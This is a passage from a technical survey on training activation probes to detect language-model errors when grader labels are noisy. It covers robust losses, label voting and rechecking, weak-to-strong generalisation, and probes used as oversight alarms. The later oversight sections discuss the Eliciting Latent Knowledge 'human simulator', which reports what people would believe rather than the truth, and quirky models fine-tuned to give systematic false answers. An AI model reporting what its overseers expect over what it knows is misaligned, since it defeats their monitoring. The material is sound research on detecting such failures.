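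Their more dependable benefit is that the probe outputs usable probabilities. Someone who needs only a single cut-off can use a simpler method, ordinary logistic regression with weighted labels, for which Natarajan and colleagues also prove a guarantee. In the running example, answers labelled wrong get a weight of 0.45 and answers labelled right get 0.55. With a cut-off of 0.5, a flexible probe trained this way flags the same answers as an unweighted probe with the cut-off of 0.55 derived earlier.

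### Losses that need no rates

Ghosh, Kumar and Sastry (2017), in *Robust Loss Functions under Label Noise for Deep Neural Networks*, give a condition under which a loss needs no correction. An answer's losses against the two labels must add up to the same constant C, whatever the probe predicts:

ℓ₁ + ℓ₀ = C.

Suppose an answer's loss if labelled wrong, ℓ₁, and its loss if labelled right always add up to a constant C. If the grader flips the labels of a share r of both right and wrong answers, a wrong answer has an average loss of (1 − r)ℓ₁ + r(C − ℓ₁), which equals rC + (1 − 2r)ℓ₁. The first term doesn't depend on the probe, and the second is the clean loss times a constant. Right answers work the same way, so the probe that minimises the noisy loss also minimises the clean one, as long as r is below one half. The logistic loss doesn't meet the constant-sum condition, because the sum of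 its losses under the two labels grows without limit as the probe's predicted probability p approaches 0 or 1.

Mean absolute error satisfies the symmetry condition, which requires the losses for the two possible labels to add up to a constant. If the probe assigns probability a to the given label, the loss is 1 − a for that label and a for the other, so the sum is always 1.

The argument weakens when m and f differ. In the running example, the noisy loss multiplies the clean loss by 0.8 for wrong answers and by 0.6 for right ones. A flexible probe trained with mean absolute error therefore flags answers with a true chance of error above 0.43, the same answers an uncorrected logistic probe flags at a cut-off of 0.5. Ghosh and colleagues prove robustness to unequal rates only if both rates are below one half and some classifier has zero loss on the true labels. ROUGE-L on full sentences doesn't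 meet the first condition, and no probe with a best possible AUROC of 0.85 meets the second. But they report that such losses held up well in experiments where the minimum loss may not have been zero.

Other losses combine this robustness with the faster training of the logistic loss. In the table, "pull" is again the slope of the loss with respect to the score. The last column shows the pull of a label to which the probe assigns a 99% probability of being false.

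| Loss | Formula | Pull at a = 0.5 | Pull at a = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic | −log a | 0.50 | 0.99 |
| Mean absolute error | 1 − a | 0.25 | 0.01 |
| Generalised cross-entropy, k = 0.7 | (1 − aᵏ)/k | 0.31 | 0.04 |
| Symmetric cross-entropy | −log a + 4(1 − a) | 1.50 | 1.03 |
| Soft bootstrapping, β = 0.8 | −β log a + (1 − β)H | 0.40 | 0.78 |

Zhang and Sabuncu's generalised cross-entropy approaches the logistic loss as k goes to 0 and becomes mean absolute error at k = 1. They introduced it because mean absolute error trained badly on CIFAR-100, a set of images in 100 classes. Mean absolute error reached 38.3% accuracy after 2,000 passes through the data, while ordinary cross-entropy reached 39.9% after seven. This problem should be much milder for a probe, which has only two classes. A typical label then starts with a probability of 0.5, where the gradient of mean absolute error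 is half that of the logistic loss, rather than about 0.01, where it is tiny.

Zhang and Sabuncu also tried ignoring every label to which the model assigned a probability below 0.5. With a two-class probe, this would discard every label that differs from the probe's prediction, including correct labels on examples the probe misclassifies. They warn against doing this early in training, when most predictions are still poor.

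Symmetric cross-entropy, introduced in *Symmetric Cross Entropy for Robust Learning with Noisy Labels* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2019), adds a "reverse" term that swaps the roles of prediction and label. This term would require the logarithm of zero, so the paper substitutes a negative constant A, which is −4 in the table. For a label of 0 or 1, the reverse term is then −A(1 − a), a multiple of mean absolute error. Under this loss, a contradicted label keeps all of its usual pull, while the pull of labels about which the probe is undecided triples. The contradicted label therefore loses influence only relative to those labels.

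Reed, Lee and colleagues (2014), in *Training Deep Neural Networks on Noisy Labels with Bootstrapping*, mix each label with the model's current prediction. In the soft version, the target for an answer is βỹ + (1 − β)p, where ỹ is the given label, p is the predicted probability and β is the weight on the label. The hard version replaces p with the predicted class, 0 or 1. The idea is that predictions improve during training and can gradually override false labels.

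Soft bootstrapping has very little effect on a logistic probe. If training holds the target fixed during each update, the pull is the ordinary pull times β, since p − [βỹ + (1 − β)p] = β(p − ỹ). The probe takes smaller steps towards the same solution. If training also differentiates through the target, the method adds a penalty on uncertain predictions, as Reed and colleagues note. The table's H is the entropy −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p), which measures this uncertainty. The penalty makes the probe more confident but barely reduces the pull of a contradicted label. In the film-review experiment, Patrini and colleagues got 57.8% and 69.0% with soft bootstrapping, slightly less than with the ordinary loss. Hard bootstrapping gained less than one percentage point.

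Another drawback of losses that nearly ignore contradicted labels is that they aren't convex, so the linear probe they produce can depend on where training starts. *Symmetrization of Loss Functions for Robust Training of Neural Networks* (2026) proves that only one non-trivial, non-increasing loss that treats all classes alike is both convex and symmetric in Ghosh's sense. This is the "unhinged" loss, which van Rooyen and colleagues studied for two classes. With a penalty on the squared weights, it gives essentially the mean-based classifier described earlier. A researcher who wants a loss that is both convex and symmetric therefore ends up with something close to a difference-of-means probe, which needs no iterative training.

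### Systematic errors

None of the losses in the last table corrects for a grader's biases. They all treat the two labels alike, so a flexible probe trained with any of them flags an answer when the grader is more likely than not to mark it wrong. If the grader rejects 35% of long correct answers and 5% of short correct ones, the probe still has the length bias described earlier.

Ghosh and colleagues also bound the loss when error rates vary between answers, as long as right and wrong answers with the same features have the same rate. If the lowest possible loss on true labels is ρ and the highest error rate is r, a probe trained on noisy labels has a loss on true labels of at most ρ/(1 − 2r). For the Gaussian clouds above, with 30% of answers wrong, the lowest mean absolute error is about 0.20. With r = 0.35 the bound is 0.67, which is too loose to be useful, since calling every answer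 right gives 0.30.

Corrected losses that use average error rates don't help either. With m = 0.10 and f = 0.20 for all answers, the average corrected label is 0.21 for long right answers and −0.21 for short ones, when both should be zero. But the unbiased loss works if each group has its own rates. The labels become 1.12 and −0.06 for short answers, where f = 0.05, and 1.18 and −0.64 for long ones, where f = 0.35. The average is then correct within each group, so the length bias disappears given enough data.

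For this to work, the researcher must know that length is the problem and have enough gold labels for each group. A random sample of 200 gold labels contains about 70 long right answers, which would only narrow the false-alarm rate for long answers to between 0.25 and 0.47. The approach also doesn't help with mistakes that a judge shares with the answering model, because no visible feature identifies those answers.

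Experiments with realistic label errors have given modest or mixed results. Patrini and colleagues trained an image classifier on a million clothing photographs whose labels were already noisy. Forward correction raised accuracy from 68.9% to 69.8%, while a model trained on only 50,000 clean labels reached 75.2%. *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* describes a 2022 study by Dawei Zhu and colleagues of text classifiers based on BERT, an earlier language model. The classifiers were robust to random label errors but not to those from weak supervision, meaning labels from automatic rules or other cheap sources. Noise-handling methods didn't always help and sometimes made the classifiers worse. A grader such as ROUGE is a form of weak supervision, so this result is more relevant to error-detecting probes than experiments with random flips are.

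### A probe trained on the model's own confidence

Few papers seem to compare these losses on activation probes, even in 2025 and 2026. Recent work more often uses them to fine-tune whole models, as *NLKI* (2025) does for small models that answer questions about images. The most direct application to activations is IRIS, from *Unsupervised Hallucination Detection by Inspecting Reasoning Processes* (Srey, Wu and Luu, 2025).

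IRIS needs no grader. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct reasons step by step about whether a statement is true, then outputs a verdict and the probability that the statement is correct. This probability becomes a soft label between 0 and 1. The probe, a small neural network with three hidden layers, reads the activation at the last token of the model's reasoning. Srey and colleagues train it with a combination of soft bootstrapping and symmetric cross-entropy. Because the probe is not linear, the results may not carry over to linear probes.

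The table shows accuracy on three sets of statements. "Best alternative" is the strongest of the other methods that use the same model without true labels. The last column shows the accuracy of the same probe trained on true labels.

| Dataset | Best alternative | IRIS | Probe with true labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| True-False | 87.5% | 90.4% | 91.3% |
| HaluEval2 | 66.0% | 70.6% | 76.7% |
| HELM | 62.1% | 68.4% | 77.8% |

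The True-False dataset contains Azaria and Mitchell's statements, most of them simple facts from tables. The other two datasets contain text written by language models, and on these the noisy labels lowered performance by 6 and 9 percentage points even with both robust methods.

It is unclear how much the choice of loss contributed. Srey and colleagues report that bootstrapping and the reverse term each improved accuracy on HELM, but that accuracy fell considerably when the reverse term had a weight above 1 or the soft labels had too little weight. Replacing the loss with absolute error lowered accuracy to 62.5%, and squared error lowered it to 58.2%. Absolute error has the strongest guarantee under random noise, but the guarantee doesn't apply here because the labels are probabilities instead of 0 or 1. Their errors are also systematic, since the model will be confident in statements it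 gets wrong.

The source of the labels mattered more on some datasets. Srey and colleagues also tried labels from SAR, a method that measures uncertainty across several sampled answers. Accuracy rose from 70.6% to 74.4% on HaluEval2 but fell from 90.4% to 73.9% on True-False. When they added misleading hints to the prompt that asks for the model's confidence, the stated probabilities all dropped to about zero. No choice of loss can correct for this, because labels that are the same for every statement contain no information about which statements are true.

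## Better labels, and probes that need fewer of them

When labels lack information, researchers have to change the data, because a different loss can't restore what is missing. They can grade each answer several times, check some labels by hand, or train the probe on something other than correctness.

### Voting

Several graders mark each answer, and the majority verdict becomes the label. If three graders each mislabel 20% of answers, independently of one another, the majority is wrong when at least two of them err:

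3 × 0.2² × 0.8 + 0.2³ = 0.096 + 0.008 = 0.104.

Taking the majority vote of three independent graders lowers a 20% error rate to 10.4%. With three independent copies of the running example's grader, the miss rate falls from 0.10 to 0.028 and the false-alarm rate from 0.20 to 0.104, which raises PPV from 0.66 to 0.80. The third grader affects the label only when the first two disagree, which happens for 32% of answers at a 20% error rate. Using the third grader only for those answers gives the same labels with an average of 2.32 gradings per answer instead of 3.

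Shared mistakes remove most of this gain. Suppose a fifth of the answers are hard, and each grader mislabels 70% of the hard ones and 7.5% of the rest. Each grader still mislabels 20% of all answers on average, but the errors of any two graders now have a correlation of 0.39, the average Kohli measured among nine model judges.

| Number of graders | Majority wrong, independent errors | Majority wrong, some answers hard for all |
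|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20.0% | 20.0% |
| 3 | 10.4% | 17.0% |
| 5 | 5.8% | 17.0% |
| 9 | 2.0% | 18.0% |

On the hard answers, a majority of three is wrong 78% of the time, more often than a single grader. With enough graders, the vote gets every easy answer right and every hard one wrong, so the error rate climbs back to 20%. Because voting removes random errors but makes shared ones more common, hard answers account for 70% of a single grader's mistakes here and 92% of those made by a majority of three. The remaining false labels therefore follow a clearer pattern, which a probe can learn.

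Kohli's judges behaved much like this. On one dataset, the best judge was right 84.2% of the time and the panel 77.7%. On another, removing a judge raised the panel's accuracy in six of nine cases. Asking the judges to reason step by step raised the correlation between their errors to 0.46 and lowered the panel's accuracy from 72.0% to 69.2%.

People seem to share fewer mistakes than models do. Kohli estimates that ten human labels on the same items are worth about four to six independent votes, while labels from the nine models are worth just over two. *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* found that when two annotators agreed, they were right 89% of the time. That is close to the 92% expected if equally skilled annotators made independent errors when choosing between two labels.

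### Dropping disputed answers

Researchers can keep only the answers on which all graders agree, instead of settling disputes by vote. Three independent graders who each have a 20% error rate agree on 52% of the answers, and only 1.5% of those labels are false. In the example with hard answers, 71% of the answers remain and 9.7% of their labels are false, almost all of them because the three graders made the same mistake. Kohli's nine judges agreed on 319 of 1,000 items and were wrong on 9.1% of those, compared with about 0.02% for independent judges. On the other 681 items, the majority was wrong 36.9% of the time.

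The filter improves the labels but also removes difficult answers, whose share falls from 20% to 10% in the example. With one-sided graders, the filter also changes the share of wrong answers. Three independent copies of the running example's grader agree more often about wrong answers than about right ones, so the share of wrong answers rises from 30% to 38%, and a probe trained on the remaining answers will overestimate the chance of error.

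The bigger risk is in testing, because a probe looks better on a test set without disputed answers. On the benchmark TRIVIA+, a language model judge used as a detector matched 74.9% of the clean test labels. Replacing 15% of those labels with the verdicts of dissenting annotators lowered the match to 72.4%. Flipping a share d of the labels lowers accuracy by d(2x − 1), where x is the detector's original accuracy on the relabeled answers, so here x was about 58%. Its accuracy on the rest was about 78%, so dropping the disputed answers would have raised its score by about three percentage points.

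It is therefore safer to drop disputed answers only from the training set. Those in the test set need careful checking by hand.

### Rechecking selected labels

Hand-checking finds more errors for the same effort if it concentrates on labels that are likely to be false. One sign that a label may be false is that a probe's prediction differs from it, which is also the idea behind confident learning. The prediction has to be for an answer the probe wasn't trained on, since the probe may have memorised the labels in its training data.

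In the running example, 170 of the 1,000 labels are wrong. Suppose the probe classifies 80% of answers correctly, both among those with wrong labels and among those with correct ones. It then contradicts 136 of the wrong labels and 166 of the 830 correct ones. Rechecking these 302 answers would correct 136 labels and cut the error rate from 17% to 3.4%. Rechecking 302 answers chosen at random would correct about 51.

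Real gains will be smaller, because a probe trained on the grader's labels learns some of the grader's systematic errors. If both mark correct long answers as wrong, they agree, so nobody rechecks those labels. The method therefore works best against random errors.

It also makes the labels a biased test of the same probe. The probe agrees with all 34 false labels that remain, so each counts as a success. The probe would score 83.4% on the rechecked labels, although its true accuracy is 80%. Checking a random sample of the agreements as well would reveal this bias.

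When wrong answers are rare and the grader mostly errs by marking right answers wrong, it is simpler to recheck everything the grader marked wrong. If 5% of answers are wrong, the running example's grader marks 235 of 1,000 as wrong, and 190 of those are actually right. Checking the 235 removes every false alarm, random or systematic, and leaves five false labels in the whole set, all of them wrong answers the grader missed. If the grader is a model that shares the answering model's false beliefs, these may be the errors that matter most.

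### Combining weak graders

Weak supervision can also combine several cheap graders of different kinds. In April 2026, Salehmohamed, Thakkar and colleagues (2026), in *Weakly Supervised Distillation of Hallucination Signals into Transformer Representations*, applied it to answers that LLaMA-2-7B gave to questions from SQuAD v2. Each question comes with a passage, and some can't be answered from it. Every answer received two labels:

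- The rule-based label is "right" if the answer contains a reference answer or, failing that, if its embedding has a cosine similarity of at least 0.72 to a reference. On an unanswerable question, it is "right" only if the model declined to answer in one of several stock phrases.
- The judge's label is the verdict of Mistral-7B-Instruct on whether the passage fully supports the answer.

Accepting an answer that passes either of two tests, rather than taking a vote, lowers the false-alarm rate f and raises the miss rate m. If two independent tests each have m = 0.10 and f = 0.20, combining them this way gives m = 0.19 and f = 0.04. This is a sensible trade for string matching, which mostly errs by rejecting correct answers.

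However, the main experiments don't test the combination. Salehmohamed and colleagues trained their probes on the judge's label alone and used the other label to study disagreements. They compared five nonlinear neural networks that read the activations of all 32 layers. AUROC on the test set ranged from 0.744, for a small network that reads one average activation, to 0.858, for a transformer that processes each layer and then combines them.

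The test labels come from the same automatic pipeline, without a human check. The 0.858 therefore shows how well the probe predicts automatic verdicts, and any habit of the judge that is visible in the activations would raise it. The small network also scored 0.953 on the training data, so it had probably memorised many labels, including false ones. (The paper counts 15,000 answers, but its 10,500 for training and development and 5,000 for testing add up to 15,500.)

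The two kinds of label may have little in common. Similarity to the reference, which helps determine the rule-based label, ranked the test answers slightly worse than chance, with AUROCs of 0.41 to 0.42. This may be partly because unanswerable questions have no reference. Disagreements mostly involved answers that resembled the reference but went beyond what the passage supports. Salehmohamed and colleagues suggest having people check these cases, which would be a form of the targeted rechecking described above.

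### Guessing the labels from the activations

Other methods do almost entirely without a grader during training. Du, Xiao and Li (2024), in *HaloScope*, introduced an early one, which starts from a large set of unlabelled answers:

1. Store the activation at the last token of each answer, and subtract the average over all answers.
2. Use singular value decomposition to find the k directions v₁, …, v_k along which the activations vary most, with singular values σ₁, …, σ_k that measure how much.
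3. Give each answer with centred activation x the score (1/k)·Σ σⱼ(x·vⱼ)², which is large if the answer lies far from the average along these directions.
4. Label the answers above a threshold "wrong" and the others "right", and train a small neural network on these labels.

The method relies on wrong answers being a minority that lies far from the overall average. Suppose correctness is the main direction of variation, with a gap of d between the average right answer and the average wrong one. If 30% of answers are wrong, the overall average lies 0.3d from the average right answer and 0.7d from the average wrong one, so the squared distances are 0.09d² and 0.49d². At 50% wrong, the two distances are equal and the score is useless, and above 50% the labels are reversed.

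On TruthfulQA with LLaMA-2-7B-chat, HaloScope reached an AUROC of 0.786, compared with 0.810 for a classifier trained on labels for every answer. Du and colleagues still used 100 labelled answers to choose the layer, the threshold and k. Those labels and the test labels came from BLEURT, a learned measure of text similarity, with a cut-off of 0.5.

HaloScope replaces grading errors with a different systematic error, because the activations may vary most along a direction unrelated to correctness. Suppose half the answers are long, answers split 70/30 on correctness, and correctness shifts the activations by d while length shifts them by 2d. Length then contributes a variance of 0.25 × (2d)² = d², and correctness only 0.3 × 0.7 × d² = 0.21d². The direction of greatest variance would follow length, and labels based on it would give little information about which answers are wrong.

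### A few labels and many guesses

A small labelled set can guide such a method. In *Steer LLM Latents for Hallucination Detection*, Park, Du and colleagues (2025) start with 32 labelled answers on TruthfulQA and 64 on other question sets. They learn a "Truthfulness Separator Vector" and add it to the activations at one layer after the model has written its answer. The remaining layers process the shifted activations, and the answer's representation r is the final layer's vector for the last token, scaled to length 1.

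Training has two stages. In the first, the method keeps a prototype for each class, a running average of the representations of its examples, and computes

P(wrong) = exp(10·μ_w·r) / [exp(10·μ_w·r) + exp(10·μ_r·r)],

where μ_w and μ_r are the prototypes for wrong and right answers. It adjusts the added vector until the labelled answers lie close to their own prototypes. In the second stage, it gives each unlabelled answer a provisional label, or pseudo-label. An optimal transport algorithm keeps these labels close to the probabilities above while making the share of wrong answers match the share in the labelled set. The method then keeps the 128 most confident pseudo-labels and trains again on the enlarged set.

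For LLaMA-3.1-8B on TruthfulQA, the AUROC was 0.842 with 32 labelled training answers and 0.855 when every training answer had a label. On TriviaQA, the scores were 0.840 and 0.872. Choosing settings required another 100 labelled answers, so the method needed about 130 labels in total.

The new source of error is the first-stage detector, whose mistakes become training labels. About 95% of the 128 pseudo-labels on TruthfulQA were correct, and 89% on TriviaQA. The pseudo-labels raised the AUROC on TruthfulQA from 0.809 to 0.842. When Park and colleagues flipped correct pseudo-labels until 25% were false, the AUROC fell to 0.813, removing nearly all the gain. Keeping only confident pseudo-labels also favours easy answers, as dropping disputed labels does.

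Errors in the starting set could do more harm, because everything else builds on it. The running example's grader would mislabel about five of 32. With only 32 answers, a researcher can check each one carefully.

Park and colleagues used BLEURT labels in their main experiments, then evaluated the methods again with labels from GPT-4o. The table shows the AUROCs on TruthfulQA.

| Method | LLaMA-3.1-8B, BLEURT | LLaMA-3.1-8B, GPT-4o | Qwen-2.5-7B, BLEURT | Qwen-2.5-7B, GPT-4o |
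|---|---|---|---|---|
| HaloScope | 0.706 | 0.633 | 0.813 | 0.634 |
| Azaria and Mitchell's network, all labels | 0.782 | 0.707 | 0.817 | 0.677 |
| Truthfulness Separator Vector | 0.842 | 0.751 | 0.873 | 0.872 |

Five of the six comparisons show a clear drop, and on Qwen, HaloScope loses more than half of its lead over random guessing. Some of the apparent success was probably specific to how BLEURT grades answers. The separator vector scores highest with either grader, so its advantage over the other two methods is more trustworthy than its exact score.

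### Predicting uncertainty instead of correctness

Kossen, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Semantic Entropy Probes*, remove correctness from the training labels altogether. Their linear probe predicts whether the model would give different answers if asked again. To make the labels, they sample ten answers to each question and group those with the same meaning, using a language model that checks whether each of two answers implies the other. If a share p_c of the samples falls in group c, the semantic entropy is

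H = −Σ p_c log p_c.

Ten answers with the same meaning have an entropy of 0, a split of six, three and one gives 0.90, and ten different meanings give 2.30. A cut-off divides the questions into high-entropy and low-entropy groups, and it is chosen to keep the values in each group as close as possible to that group's average. Logistic regression then learns to predict the group from the activation of a single answer, so the finished probe needs no sampling.

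On the question sets used for training, these probes did about as well at detecting wrong answers as probes trained on correctness, with average differences in AUROC between −0.020 and +0.028. On new question sets, their AUROC was higher by 0.022 to 0.105.

Kossen and colleagues suggest that noise in the correctness labels may be one reason. Their results fit this to some extent. The advantage on new question sets was 0.077 to 0.105 for short answers, which they graded by word overlap, and 0.022 to 0.062 for full sentences, which GPT-4 graded. But word overlap works best on short answers, and the two sets of results also came from different models. They also suggest that correctness probes learn features that predict errors only in their own training data, such as a topic on which the model is weak.

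Entropy labels have their own systematic error. Self-consistent errors, which a model repeats every time, have an entropy near zero, so a probe trained on entropy learns to classify them as correct. Adding more questions doesn't fix this, and neither does a better grader, since entropy labels don't use one. The probe can also learn shortcuts. On the medical question set BioASQ, a probe for Llama-2-7B could predict entropy well largely by recognising yes-or-no questions, which allow few different answers.

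### Many cheap labels or a few checked ones

A fixed budget can buy many graded answers or a few checked ones, and which is better depends mainly on the kind of noise. The next table compares 200 checked answers with 2,000 graded ones, which cost the same if a check costs ten times as much as a grading. It gives the true AUROC of a difference-of-means probe on Gaussian activations in 100 dimensions, with 30% of answers wrong and a best possible AUROC of 0.85. The grader has m = 0.10 and f = 0.20 in every row, and its length bias is taken from the earlier example.

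| Grader's errors | 200 checked answers | 2,000 graded answers |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.76 | 0.82 |
| Biased by length, which shifts activations as far as correctness | 0.76 | 0.80 |
| Biased by length, which shifts activations twice as far | 0.76 | 0.73 |

In the last row, even unlimited graded answers would leave the probe at 0.73. If the errors are random, a checked label is worth only about 2.4 graded ones for training, so checked labels are worth buying only when each costs less than about 2.4 graded ones.

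Mallen and Belrose (2024), in *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation*, studied the same choice experimentally. They fine-tuned Llama-3 8B on yes-or-no versions of language tasks, first on cheap labels from a much smaller model and then on correct labels, which cost ten times as much. A small model's errors follow patterns, so these labels make a more realistic test than randomly flipped ones. The table gives the best result for each budget, with budgets stated as the number of correct labels they could buy.

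| Budget | Best accuracy | Share of labels that were cheap |
|---|---|---|
| 65 | 70% | 100% |
| 257 | 77% | 90% |
| 1,025 | 82% | 30% |
| 4,097 | 87% | 0% |

At a budget of 257, the best mix was roughly 140 correct labels and 1,200 cheap ones. Mallen and Belrose also tried spending the correct labels on examples the model was unsure about after the first stage. Accuracy at that budget rose from 77% to 79%, which could be chance, and the method made no difference at budgets of 1,025 or above. They trained the whole model, so the best mix may change at different budgets for a linear probe.

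If wrong answers are rare, few verified errors will be available for training a probe. Tyagi and Heimersheim (2025), in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, trained probes to detect spam and dishonest answers from one to ten positive examples. Using all the negative examples, 1,750 for spam and 340 for dishonesty, raised the AUROC of the best probes by about 0.05 on average compared with using equal numbers of positive and negative examples. With 50 or more positive examples, the benefit almost disappeared. Adding positive examples written by a language model helped about as much as doubling the real ones, but adding ten or twenty synthetic examples for each real one made the probes worse. For error detection, where errors are the positive examples, this suggests checking the answers marked wrong and using the far more numerous answers marked right without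 checking them.

The budgets in these experiments don't include the test set, which already had correct labels. Most researchers training a probe would have to pay for test labels too. With 200 checked test answers, an AUROC of 0.85 is uncertain by about ±0.06, so researchers with a small budget may have to spend most of it on testing and train the probe on cheap labels.

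## Using such probes for oversight

Laboratories most need probes for answers that nobody has graded, including answers too hard for their graders to judge. A probe is useful for these answers only if it can correctly judge some that the graders would misjudge.

### When a probe beats its labels

Random errors average out, so a probe can be more accurate than the labels it learned from. The running example's grader labels 83% of answers correctly. Suppose the activations of right and wrong answers form two Gaussian clouds, and the best possible probe has an AUROC of 0.95. With enough of this grader's labels, a probe would classify 89% of answers correctly. If the best possible AUROC were 0.85, the probe would classify only 80% correctly, which is worse than the grader. The probe and the grader would be equally accurate at a best possible AUROC of about 0.89.

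Judges with a reference answer match human grades on roughly 90% of short answers, and most probes score below that on answers that models write themselves. A probe will therefore rarely beat such a judge. It is more likely to beat weaker graders, such as judges without a reference.

A simple probe also can't copy mistakes that follow no pattern in the activations. *Trust Functions* (2026), a paper on deciding which of a weak grader's labels to believe, cites work by Charikar and colleagues from 2024 that ties the gain to "misfit", the distance between a trained model's outputs and its labels. For a least-squares probe, this follows from Pythagoras's theorem. If some choice of weights reproduces the truth exactly, then with unlimited data

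grader's error = misfit + probe's error,

where each term is a mean squared difference. The grader's error compares the labels with the truth, and the probe's error compares its outputs with the truth. In the running example, the grader's error is the share of false labels, 0.17.

| What the probe learns about the grader | Misfit | Probe's error |
|---|---|---|
| Only its average error rates, because its mistakes are random | 0.139 | 0.031 |
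| That it rejects 35% of long right answers and 5% of short ones | 0.123 | 0.047 |
| Every verdict | 0 | 0.170 |

In the first two rows, a cut-off of 0.5 still classifies every answer correctly, because the grader accepts most right answers of either length.

Anyone can measure the misfit without true labels, but a large misfit isn't always a good sign. A probe that learned nothing and gave every answer a score of 0.41 would have a misfit of 0.24. Because that probe can't represent the truth, the formula doesn't apply to it.

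### Weak-to-strong generalisation

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) made this effect a research topic in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*. They fine-tuned a strong language model on the predictions of a weaker one, as a stand-in for people supervising models more capable than themselves. Their measure of success was the share of the performance gap that the strong model, or student, recovered:

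(student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor).

The ceiling is the strong model's accuracy after training on true labels. If the supervisor's accuracy is 60%, the ceiling is 90% and the student reaches 75%, the student has recovered half the gap between the supervisor and the ceiling.

On standard language tasks, students recovered more than 20% of the gap even with far smaller supervisors, and the largest students often recovered over half. With the weakest supervisor and the strongest student, an extra loss term raised the median recovery from about 25% to nearly 80%. This term rewards the student for confidence in its own predictions, much as hard bootstrapping does. Students usually recovered only about 10% of the gap when predicting which chatbot replies people prefer.

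Later theoretical work tries to explain why a student trained to fit its teacher's labels doesn't simply reproduce them. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) groups earlier explanations by their assumptions. In some, the student can represent more than the teacher. In others, it has a stronger or different penalty on its weights, or training stops before it absorbs the teacher's errors.

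The same paper shows that a student can improve on its teacher without any of these advantages. Both are least-squares models with the same features and no penalty, and the student trains to convergence on new inputs that the teacher has labelled. If the student had at least as many examples as weights, it would reproduce the teacher exactly, because the teacher's outputs are a linear function of the same features. With fewer examples, it learns only part of the teacher's weights. Roughly, it does better than the teacher if the part it misses contains more error than truth.

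Pretraining can also give the student a skill the teacher lacks. In the model studied in *On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025), the student already has a hard, general skill that the teacher can't learn, and the teacher's labels add an easier, specialised one. Too much training on those labels can make the student forget the hard skill. *From Linear to Nonlinear* (Oh, Song and Yun, 2025) found a similar pattern in small neural networks. When data was plentiful, the student corrected the teacher's labels early in training, but further training could make the student worse. The student overfitted when data was scarce, and whether this did any harm depended on the amount of data.

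A linear probe can't cause this kind of forgetting, because training it leaves the language model unchanged. Its labels only have to show which direction in the activations tracks correctness. The probe should therefore beat its grader when:

- the activations separate right from wrong answers better than the grader does;
- the grader's mistakes are random, or depend on things that the activations don't reveal;
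- a penalty, early stopping or a large training set keeps the probe from memorising individual mistakes.

Systematic errors break the second condition. According to the theory that *Trust Functions* summarises, students inherit a teacher's systematic mistakes unless the geometry of the data lets them correct those mistakes. The probe trained on CoLA's doubtful grammar labels may be an example.

### The truth, or what the grader would say

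Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) give the main reason for pessimism in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. They imagine an AI system guarding a diamond in a vault. One model predicts what the security camera will show, which requires it to represent what is happening in the vault. A second model, called the reporter, reads the first model's internal state and answers questions, such as whether the diamond is still there. People train the reporter on cases they can judge from the footage.

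Two very different reporters would pass this training: a "direct translator", which reports what the first model represents as true, and a "human simulator", which reports what a person watching the footage would believe. They give the same answers unless a thief puts a picture of the diamond in front of the camera, in which case the human simulator reports that the diamond is safe.

Grading errors give a human simulator a lower training loss than a direct translator. Suppose the labellers misjudge 2% of the training cases. The direct translator does best by giving its answers 98% confidence, for an average logistic loss of 0.098. A perfect human simulator also predicts the labellers' mistakes, so its loss is zero. Collecting more labels from the same people wouldn't remove this advantage.

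Christiano and colleagues considered penalising complicated or slow reporters, since simulating a person takes a lot of computation. But direct translation could be even more complicated than simulating a person if the first model represents the world very differently from how people do. They consider the worst case and reject a training method if they can describe a plausible way for it to fail, so they don't show that it usually would.

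A linear probe is too simple to simulate a grader itself, so it can only read off such a simulation if the language model has already computed one. Training on human text probably gives models some representation of what people believe, including common misconceptions. Burns and colleagues acknowledge a related limitation of their own experiments: human errors may be easier for a strong model to imitate than a small model's errors, which would make their results too optimistic about human supervision.

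### Tests with quirky models

Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) tested a version of this problem in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models*. They fine-tuned language models on 12 datasets to answer correctly when the prompt mentioned "Alice" and to make systematic errors when it mentioned "Bob". They then trained linear probes on activations from Alice's prompts, with correct labels, and tested them on activations from Bob's. Because Alice's answers are correct, a probe trained on her prompts could have learned to track either the truth or the answer of whichever person the prompt names.

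The probes mostly tracked the truth, especially in the middle layers. The best method was logistic regression on contrast pairs, which are the activations for the same question with each of two opposite answers. It recovered 89% of the AUROC gap between the models' outputs for Alice and for Bob, and 75% on questions harder than those in its training set. For example, if a model's outputs had AUROCs of 0.95 for Alice and 0.35 for Bob, recovering 89% of the gap would give the probe an AUROC of 0.88, and recovering 75% would give it 0.80. A separate method that looks for unusual internal activity flagged untruthful behaviour with an AUROC of 0.95.

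This is good evidence that a probe can stay accurate on harder questions and when the model's output is false. But the probes were trained only on correct labels. Labels from an ordinary grader include cases where the grader was fooled, and a human simulator fits those labels better than a probe that tracks the truth. The models also learned the errors late, in fine-tuning, when they may already have had a clear representation of the truth. Misconceptions that a model picks up in pretraining may be harder to separate from the truth.

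### A probe as an alarm

The simplest use of a probe is to flag answers for a person or a stronger model to check. When errors are rare, most flagged answers are correct even if the probe is good. The next table assumes that 100 of 10,000 answers are wrong and that the probe's scores are Gaussian. The first row uses the AUROC that *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* reports for a linear probe on Llama-3.3-70B.

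| AUROC | Errors caught with 99 false alarms | Share of those alarms that are false | False alarms if the probe catches 80 errors | Share of those alarms that are false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.87 | 23 | 81% | 2,240 | 97% |
| 0.95 | 50 | 66% | 680 | 89% |
| 0.99 | 83 | 54% | 71 | 47% |

The share of a probe's alarms that are correct on a model that makes many errors doesn't carry over to a model that makes few. *Features as Rewards* (Prasad, Watts and colleagues, 2026) reports that 85% of its hallucination probe's alarms were correct and that the probe caught 56% of hallucinated claims. If 30% of the claims were hallucinated, the probe falsely flagged about 4% of the true ones. If only 1% were hallucinated and the probe still caught 56% of those and falsely flagged 4% of the true claims, 88% of its alarms would be false.

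Grading errors make it harder to set the probe's threshold. Suppose the probe with an AUROC of 0.95 catches 50 errors with 99 false alarms, and the running example's grader labels all 10,000 answers. If the grader's mistakes are random, it labels 90 wrong answers and 1,980 right ones as wrong.

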